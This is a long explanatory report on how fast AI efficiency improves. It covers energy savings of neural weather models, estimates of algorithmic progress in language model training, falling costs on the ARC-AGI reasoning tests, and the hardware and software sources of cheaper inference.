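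The range is so wide partly because networks take very different amounts of energy to train. Colfescu and colleagues put the figure at 37 kWh for an early network from 2022 and 62,000 kWh for Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Training with little computing power can now give good results. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on no more than two graphics chips. Its error score for the five-day pressure pattern is within 1.5% of that of GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble, although its score for the next day's temperature near the ground is 29% worse. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes how to produce an ensemble without extra training, by making small random changes to an existing network's parameters.

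Climate researchers don't always have ready-made training data. For *HiRO-ACE* (2025), a pair of networks that produces detailed rainfall maps, the data came from a ten-year global simulation with 3 km cells that used more than 800 gigajoules. Training took 6 to 8 gigajoules, and the networks use about 4 to produce ten years of maps. Counting the energy for both data and training, N is 807/796, or just over 1, so the networks save energy overall by the second decade they simulate, if the user needs only rainfall.

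All these calculations hold only if the network replaces the physics-based model, but ECMWF and NOAA run both. NOAA also combines its two ensembles into a third, which Unofficial Networks reports is consistently better than either alone. ECMWF (2026) writes that it doesn't intend to replace physics-based modelling. So far, the agencies have used the networks to get better forecasts with a little extra computing, and have not yet achieved the thousandfold saving.

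## The compute needed to train a language model to a given level

The largest reported efficiency gain for language models is about 22,000x. Researchers estimated it by fitting a curve to hundreds of published models and extending it over nine years, whereas the gains in 3D reconstruction and weather forecasting were measured by timing an old program against a new one. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain comes from one invention, the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. For a very small model, the known improvements since 2012 come to less than 100x.

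A language model's pretraining loss is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because no model can predict every word that a person will write.

### A trend through 231 models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of these models, they knew the loss on a standard collection of text, the publication date, the number of parameters (N) and the number of pieces of training text (D).

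They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss L to the size of the training run:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. (In practice Ho and colleagues mostly left out E, because their data could not determine it.) To allow for progress, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow at a steady rate with the year Y:

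N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

A model from year Y then has the same loss as a larger model trained on more text in the reference year Y₀. The fitted rates n and d best explain why newer models have lower losses than older ones of the same size. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. If effective size and effective text each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

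Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a reduction of a little under 3x a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000x from better methods. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did, and effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. People often quote the 22,000x figure for 2012 to 2023, the years the data cover.

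Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000x, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such a comparison. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. The formula also combines gains from better training text with gains from better use of the same text.

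Anson Ho, the lead author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the formula also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given moment, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5x to 64x.

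### Testing the inventions one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x efficiency gain experimentally. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, trained each altered model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
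| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a different nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09x |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05x |

None of these gains reaches 2x, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a second Transformer with four of its components changed back to early versions. Multiplying the separate gains implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. When they also included the switch to the Transformer itself, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the actual gain was 7.9x.

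They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component from a modern network can similarly hurt its performance, which makes the component look more valuable than it was when developers first adopted it.

The 7.9x applies at a loss of 5.3, roughly what a Transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP. Three other improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates: about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, up to 3x for better training text, and about 1.6x for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, which is 290 times too small to explain 22,000x.

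### A gain that grows with the training run

Scale may explain most of the shortfall. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text in order and has to store information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can compare each piece of text directly with the earlier pieces.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the loss. The formulas give the amount by which the loss exceeds an irreducible 1.9, where C is the training compute in FLOP.

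| Network | Loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The LSTM has the smallest exponent, so its loss falls most slowly as compute grows. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements between them reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at any target loss.

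These formulas show how one invention can produce an ever larger multiplier. Take an early Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. Its loss is 74.9 × (10^18)^(−0.089), or 1.87 above the irreducible loss. An LSTM reaches the same level when 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 1.87, which gives C = 6.2 × 10^19. It therefore needs 62 times as much compute. For a Transformer trained with compute C, the general formula is

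gain = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14x |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62x |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400x |

Every row compares the same two designs. The compute used to train notable models has grown by about 4.1x a year. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only increased training compute at that rate would have seen the gain over LSTMs rise by 59% a year, since 4.1^0.328 is 1.59.

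Under these conditions, the rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as high.

A related problem had already appeared in image recognition. Epoch AI found that the measured rate of progress could vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy, because old networks may barely be able to reach a hard target.

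### How the account reaches 3,360x

The balance between model size and training text also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that training text should grow as fast as model size. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments with small models.

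By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer following the 2020 advice with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion pieces of text. The better choice is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion pieces. This correction alone improves efficiency 3.7x at that scale and about 7x at 10^23 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers followed the old advice, which is uncertain for many models.

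At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the account has three factors:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers balanced according to the 2020 advice
- 3.7x from correcting the balance
- 2.6x from everything else, including 2x for mixture-of-experts designs

The factors multiply to about 3,360x. The first two alone give about 1,300x, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is close to the 1,400x in the table above because the early Transformer's formula already assumes the correct balance. The remaining 6.5x needed to reach 22,000x could come from better text, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

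Ho and colleagues got a very different estimate when they added a separate term for the Transformer to their formula. They put its gain at only 7.2x, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. In that formula the gain hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2x at 10^25. If the Transformer's real advantage grows as training runs get larger, much of that growth would appear in the formula as steady yearly progress rather than as part of the Transformer's gain.

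The 3,360x figure is extrapolated from very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. Each was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The Transformer's trend line must be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 compute budget. The LSTM's must be extended by about eight, to roughly 10^25 FLOP, because an LSTM would need that much compute to match a 2023 Transformer.

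Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a lot. If the gap between them were 25% smaller or larger, and the lines still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485x or 35,860x. The LSTM's exponent could also be too low, since researchers have spent years learning to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Epoch AI accepts that gains that grow with scale probably explain much of the measured progress, but warns that this growth could change at larger scales.

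If the account is roughly right, the 22,000x is poor evidence that early language models wasted nearly all of their compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, better methods might have reduced the compute needed by only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32x gain from a decade of hardware efficiency doubling every two years. The much larger saving applies to training runs that nobody could afford at the time, such as training an LSTM with 10^25 FLOP.

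### Rates from under 2x to 60x a year

Other estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper covers a longer period by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's position depends on its scores and on the difficulty of the tests, which is estimated from which models do well on them.

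They then assumed that a model's capability is k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and text. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising capability by that much through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the estimated efficiency gain is about 6x a year.

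That figure is very sensitive to k. A low k means extra compute does little for capability, so a given improvement counts as a larger gain in efficiency. The estimated gain was 5x and 4x a year using the first two Llama generations and 20x using the third, and the full range was 1x to 50x. The formula also assumes the gain is the same at every scale, because the team did not have enough data to test this.

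Benchmark scores can improve faster than loss for several reasons. Developers choose training text that resembles the tests, and after pretraining they tune models to answer questions and follow instructions. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10x on tests of science and mathematics. However, these models use far more compute for each answer. Some developers also train specifically for the benchmarks, which can raise scores more than it raises usefulness.

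The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line and by about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines.

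Catching up is easier than reaching a level for the first time, because a later developer knows that the goal is possible and can distil a larger model. The estimates leave out the larger model's compute and the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

One objection is that the first model to reach a level may have been unusually wasteful. xAI's Grok 3 is the starting point for one of the lines. About a week after its release, Anthropic released a model at the same level that had probably taken far less compute. The line therefore drops steeply, although training had not become ten times more efficient in a week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 5^12 times, or about 240 million times, in a year.

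The objection affects the average much more than the median. Leaving out two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x. The median is therefore the better guide to how quickly others catch up, though distillation and training for the tests still inflate it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | small models retrained with methods and text from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57x |
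| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstruction from experiments, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | merged benchmarks | about 6x |
| MIRI | catch-up on benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x |

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency improves about 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. Epoch AI derives a lower rate, 2x to 5x a year, from a direct comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

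### Better text or better methods

If efficiency improved 10x a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved this much, because the two networks are broadly similar. The training text may have improved more than the networks did, which would explain part of such a gain.

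Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they heavily filter and rewrite text, generate much of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge thinks developers mostly enlarged their models and datasets from 2022 to 2024, but sees signs that new network designs and better rules for adjusting parameters have begun to contribute more.

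The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment supports the claim for small models. Between 2019 and 2025, newer text gave a 12.0x gain and newer methods gave 3.7x. Multiplying these gives 44x, but the combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is well below 3x a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, too little to benefit from improvements that matter at scale. They tested filtered web text but not text from paid experts or other models. And many changes to networks since 2019 were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing or made long texts practical to process. Those benefits don't appear as compute savings in a small run.

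Large models may gain less than 12.0x from better text, because they have spare capacity for useless text. In a large run, a developer who filters strictly also runs out of text and has to repeat it, which can be worse than including lower-quality text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, in which most older web collections were within about 3x of one another in efficiency. The study claimed a 10x gain for its own new collection.

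### Why nanochat cost 600 times less than GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, for about $43,000. By early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train nanochat, a model with the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, in three hours on eight H100 chips for $73. The cost had fallen about 600x in seven years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to check his view that the core learning methods have improved much less than people think. He suggests the following split.

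| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning methods | 5x |
| Programs better tuned to the chips | 2.5x |
| Better training text | 8x |
| Together | 600x |

The hardware figure follows from a measured trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year. Byrnes guessed the other factors, choosing plausible values that would multiply to 600. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, which came out seven months later, offers a partial check. Its 3.7x for methods and 12.0x for text are fairly close to his 5x and 8x. But if methods and text together gave only 15x, the product would be 6 × 2.5 × 15 = 225, leaving a factor of 2.7 unexplained. Newer techniques in nanochat, such as Muon, another rule for adjusting parameters, may account for some of that.

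Byrnes estimates that better learning methods have brought an efficiency gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training text. He attributes 2x to 3x to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2x to those they didn't test. Tuning a program to its chips can bring up to 20x if the first version was careless, but he argues that this gain can't keep growing exponentially because no chip can exceed full utilisation.

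Byrnes contrasts this with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were bringing gains of about 4x a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000x. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data, and its engineers get it back to 60%. If the company counts this repair as a 1.5x gain from algorithms and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same progress twice. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not an average over seven years.

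Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and commenters on his essay offered evidence against his view. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The commenter estimated that one of these, Muon, gave a gain of about 2x by itself. Hans Gundlach answered that the techniques fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. Byrnes originally estimated a gain of 3x to 5x from learning methods, but raised this to 10x in the second version of his essay.

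The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in the published method obviously explains why. Byrnes thinks the training text is a likely reason, since Gopher's collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, differences between developers can be as large as several years of average progress, which is the weakness Whitfill identified in the fitted trend.

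People also disagree about what to count as an efficiency gain. Byrnes leaves out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because he thinks it gives models new abilities rather than making training more efficient. A commenter objected that this training lets a small model match a much larger one that hasn't had it, which is a saving in compute by the usual definition. The saving would show up in benchmark scores but not in pretraining loss.

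Recent progress is also hard to explain by scale alone. According to AP, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Since the speedup didn't come from larger training runs, an old invention whose advantage grows with the size of the run can't explain it, and newer methods or better data must have contributed. The finding may not hold for messier tasks that are hard to grade.

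## The price of a given score on reasoning tests

The price of getting a fixed level of performance from a trained model has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. On one well-known reasoning test, a score that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle in December 2024 cost two cents in July 2026. That is a drop of more than 200,000x, but from an unusually high starting price. An estimate that excludes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition puts the gain from better methods at about 3x a year.

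### From $4,560 to two cents a puzzle

ARC-AGI is a reasoning test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers should be little help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions.

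ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, tried an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, o3 preview, with either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. According to its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the run with 1,024 attempts scored 12 percentage points higher and cost 175 times as much. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than either run for $11.64 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall in cost at about 390x. The lowest cost in the table is for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

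| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390x to fewer parallel samples, not to more efficient reasoning. But a model that can reach the same score with fewer samples is more efficient. Although GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.2 times cheaper than o3 preview was with six samples, it scored 15 points higher, and o3 preview needed 175 times as much money to gain 12 points.

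The starting price is also partly hypothetical. The cost per puzzle is the number of samples, times the length of each in tokens (pieces of text), times the price of a token:

1,024 samples × 55,700 tokens × $80 per million tokens = $4,560

The o3 preview model has no list price because the released o3 was a different model. The $80 is the price of o3-pro, a later product, and ARC Prize has changed its assumed price for o3 preview twice since the test.

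DeepSeek's model is 228,000 times cheaper than o3 preview with 1,024 samples and 1,300 times cheaper than o3 preview with six. The 1,300x figure understates the gain, because DeepSeek's model scores 13 points higher than o3 preview with six samples. If DeepSeek's model works through each puzzle twice, once for each permitted attempt, using fewer samples accounts for a factor of 512 in the 228,000x figure. Shorter reasoning and cheaper tokens account for the remaining factor of 445.

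Prices on ARC-AGI-2 have fallen as steeply. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% of its puzzles at $15.72 per puzzle. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 61.4% at 4 cents per puzzle, about 390 times cheaper. On ARC-AGI-1, people now cost more than models. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, while Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a puzzle would cost 30 to 60 cents at median wages.

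The leading models have since come close to the maximum score on all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists at least ten entries with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026.

High scores on the games were still expensive in September, and the cost depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and at medium effort it scored 38.6% for $48,090. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 98.4% for $19,285.

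### Tiny networks that revise their answers

A general language model may be a wasteful way to solve coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize gave its first paper prize of 2025 to *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, in which Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has about 7 million parameters, whereas the largest language models have around a trillion. It works in a loop:

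1. The network takes in the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of internal numbers that serve as working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, looking at the puzzle and the draft each time.
3. It uses the notes to revise the draft, then starts again from the new draft.

TRM reuses the same parameters on every pass, so it can carry out a long calculation while staying small, but it also uses more computation per answer than its size suggests. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this kind of refinement loop the defining theme of that year's competition. Others built the loop around a language model, which wrote a program, tested it on the examples and corrected it.

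Vahdati and colleagues give TRM's scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The first is far above the 5% that GPT-4o, a general language model with vastly more parameters, scored in 2024. But TRM learned from puzzles of the kind it had to solve and can do nothing else. It can't read a question in English, and it needs new training for a new kind of puzzle. Someone who only wants to solve these grids can use a much smaller model, but TRM's size is little evidence of how small a general model could be.

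The loop may not be essential either. Vakde trained an ordinary small Transformer from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090 (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). It matched TRM on the 400 public puzzles, at a total cost of about 0.17 cents per puzzle. Training on the right puzzles therefore seems to explain much of what tiny networks can do.

Larger specialists score higher. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network whose design reflects the layout of the puzzle grids. Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one H100. At $3 an hour, roughly what nanochat's developer paid per chip, that is about 3 cents a puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 2 cents a puzzle, scores 13 points higher on a less exposed set of puzzles, and can also write code. However, the specialist's cost includes all its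 training, while DeepSeek spreads its training costs over every customer.

Some comparisons set a specialized model's computing cost against a general model's retail price. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that a 150-million-parameter network from the company Pathway solves 29.5% of the public puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, solves 34.2% at a price of $0.008 each. OpenAI's price has to cover more than electricity and chips, so the difference in computing cost is probably smaller than 11x.

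Small budgets nevertheless buy much higher scores than they did a year ago. ARC Prize's competition limits the computing each entry can use. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle, using TRM as one component. In December 2026 the winning score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### How quickly prices fall elsewhere

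ARC-AGI is an extreme case, but the price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly on other tasks. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the task. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

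The price per token can mislead because reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses the cost of completing a task instead. It finds that in August 2026 a given score on an index of many tests cost about a thirtieth as much as a year earlier.

All these figures include the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. In *Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both. They looked only at open models, which any company can download and host. Competition between hosts should keep the price close to the cost of running the model, so a price cut is less likely to reflect a lower profit margin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3x a year.

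| What the estimate covers | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, from o3 preview with 1,024 samples | about 2,000x |
| ARC-AGI-1, from o3 preview with 6 samples | about 80x |
| Epoch AI, range across tasks | 9x to 900x |
| Index of many tests, year to August 2026 | about 30x |
| GPT-3.5's level, 2022 to 2024, per token | about 19x |
| *Price of Progress*, without hardware and competition | about 3x |

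Better hardware alone can't explain the gap between the last row and the others. If chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, methods and hardware together account for roughly 4x, which would leave a factor of 7 or 8 in the 30x figure unexplained. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different years and tests. Margins, faster recent progress and training aimed at the tests could all have contributed to the remaining factor.

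### Why the same answer gets cheaper

The cost of an answer is the number of tokens, times the operations per token, times the cost of each operation. The price is that cost plus a margin. Developers have reduced all three factors and the margin.

Distillation reduces the operations per token by producing a smaller model, and a model a tenth of the size costs about a tenth as much to run. A small model distilled from a large one can keep much of the large model's ability, as DistilBERT did, while one trained only on ordinary text would be worse. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes, without measuring it, that distillation is the main reason for the 3x a year in *Price of Progress*. As the largest models improve, their small copies improve too and reach scores that used to need a large model. If he is right, the fall in price depends on somebody continuing to pay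 for better large models, an expense that the price of the small copies may not include.

Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts designs, also save operations. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the operations of an ordinary model of the same size. The ordinary model would probably perform somewhat better, which would make the gain at equal performance less than tenfold. All the parameters still have to fit in memory.

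Long texts also take more computation and memory, because the model stores values for every earlier token and reads them as it writes. DeepSeek V4 Flash compresses these values. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that, with the longest input it accepts, the model needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory for stored values that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. The compression also makes room for larger batches, but the benefit is smaller for short texts.

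Larger batches raise utilisation, and lower-precision numbers ease the memory bottleneck. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 means moving a quarter as much data, and newer chips can also do arithmetic faster at lower precision. Byrnes points out that this saving has a limit, because a number can't take up less than one bit.

Reasoning models can also save tokens by writing less before they answer, but cutting the reasoning too far can raise the total cost and lower the score. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% at a cost of $49,791 with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with maximum reasoning. It probably made more moves when it reasoned less about each one.

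Finally, a company can simply charge less. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026, but customers can't tell how much of the cut came from lower operating costs and how much from a lower profit margin. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, DeepSeek charges about 98% less for text that its servers have already processed, while most of the industry charges 90% less. Reusing the earlier work saves computation, but each company chooses the size of its discount.

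| Source of the saving | Fewer operations for the same result? |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes, if the large model's training is left out |
| Sparse models | Yes |
| Compressed memory of earlier text | Yes |
| Shorter reasoning or fewer samples | Yes, if the score holds |
| Lower-precision numbers | No, the operations are cheaper |
| Larger batches | No, the chip is busier |
| Thinner margins | No |

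Only the first four are algorithmic in the strict sense. But the price of a given score can also fall when the cost of running the model stays the same. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash has the same design and token prices as the April version, but further training raised its score on Artificial Analysis's index by 10 points, putting it above the company's V4 Pro.

### Why tests exaggerate the fall

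The price per puzzle excludes what a developer spent preparing for the puzzles. ARC-AGI offers prize money and attracted 1,455 teams in 2025. The best of them trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and OpenAI had trained o3 preview on 75% of the public training set. The rules allow this training, which makes each answer cheaper. But a company with an unusual task can't count on others having already done this kind of preparation for it.

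Puzzles can also leak. Vahdati and colleagues compared scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with scores on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, for the few systems that have both. Scores were 10.8 points lower on average on the semi-private set, with a median drop of 6.1. Some of the drop may be because the semi-private puzzles are harder. Those puzzles aren't entirely secret either, because ARC Prize has to send them to outside companies' servers to test the companies' models, though it requires the companies not to keep the data.

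A newer test can show whether two models with the same score on an older one are equivalent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Different set-ups could explain part of this 28-fold gap, but GPT-6 Astra's score changed by a much smaller factor between set-ups. Comparing the prices of Sonnet and Inkling at equal ARC-AGI-1 scores would treat two very different models as equivalent.

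The starting point also matters, as it did with Grok 3 in the estimates of training compute. The fall in price is 175 times as large when measured from o3 preview with 1,024 samples as when measured from its cheaper setting. Broad indexes are less sensitive to a single wasteful run, but developers also train for the tests in them. Adjusting for hardware prices and competition doesn't remove the effect of training for the tests, so even 3x a year could be too high for work that nobody has made into a test.

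## Everyday gains of 2x to 10x and how fully chips are used

Most efficiency gains are modest and frequent. New software trains the same model on the same chips 20% faster, or a new training rule saves a third of the steps. Whether such frequent gains mean that computing is far from its best use depends on what they change. A program can keep its chip busier, up to 100%, or it can do less work, and the least work that would be enough can't be read off the chip's specifications. In a public contest to train a small language model, contributors cut the time 35-fold in two years, and the chips were hardly any busier at the end than at the start.

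### Two ceilings on speed

Under the roofline model, either arithmetic or memory traffic limits a program's speed. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the example from the MIT lecture, takes 137 billion operations, or 139 microseconds at peak speed. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 30 microseconds. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so arithmetic sets the limit and the multiplication can in theory run at peak speed.

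Between these products, a language model does many simpler steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. For one matrix, the arithmetic in such a step takes 0.02 microseconds, but reading and writing all the numbers takes 20 microseconds. If ten simple steps follow each product, and each step reads from and writes to memory separately, the product and the steps together take 339 microseconds. The arithmetic units work at full speed for only 139 of those microseconds, so utilisation is 41%.

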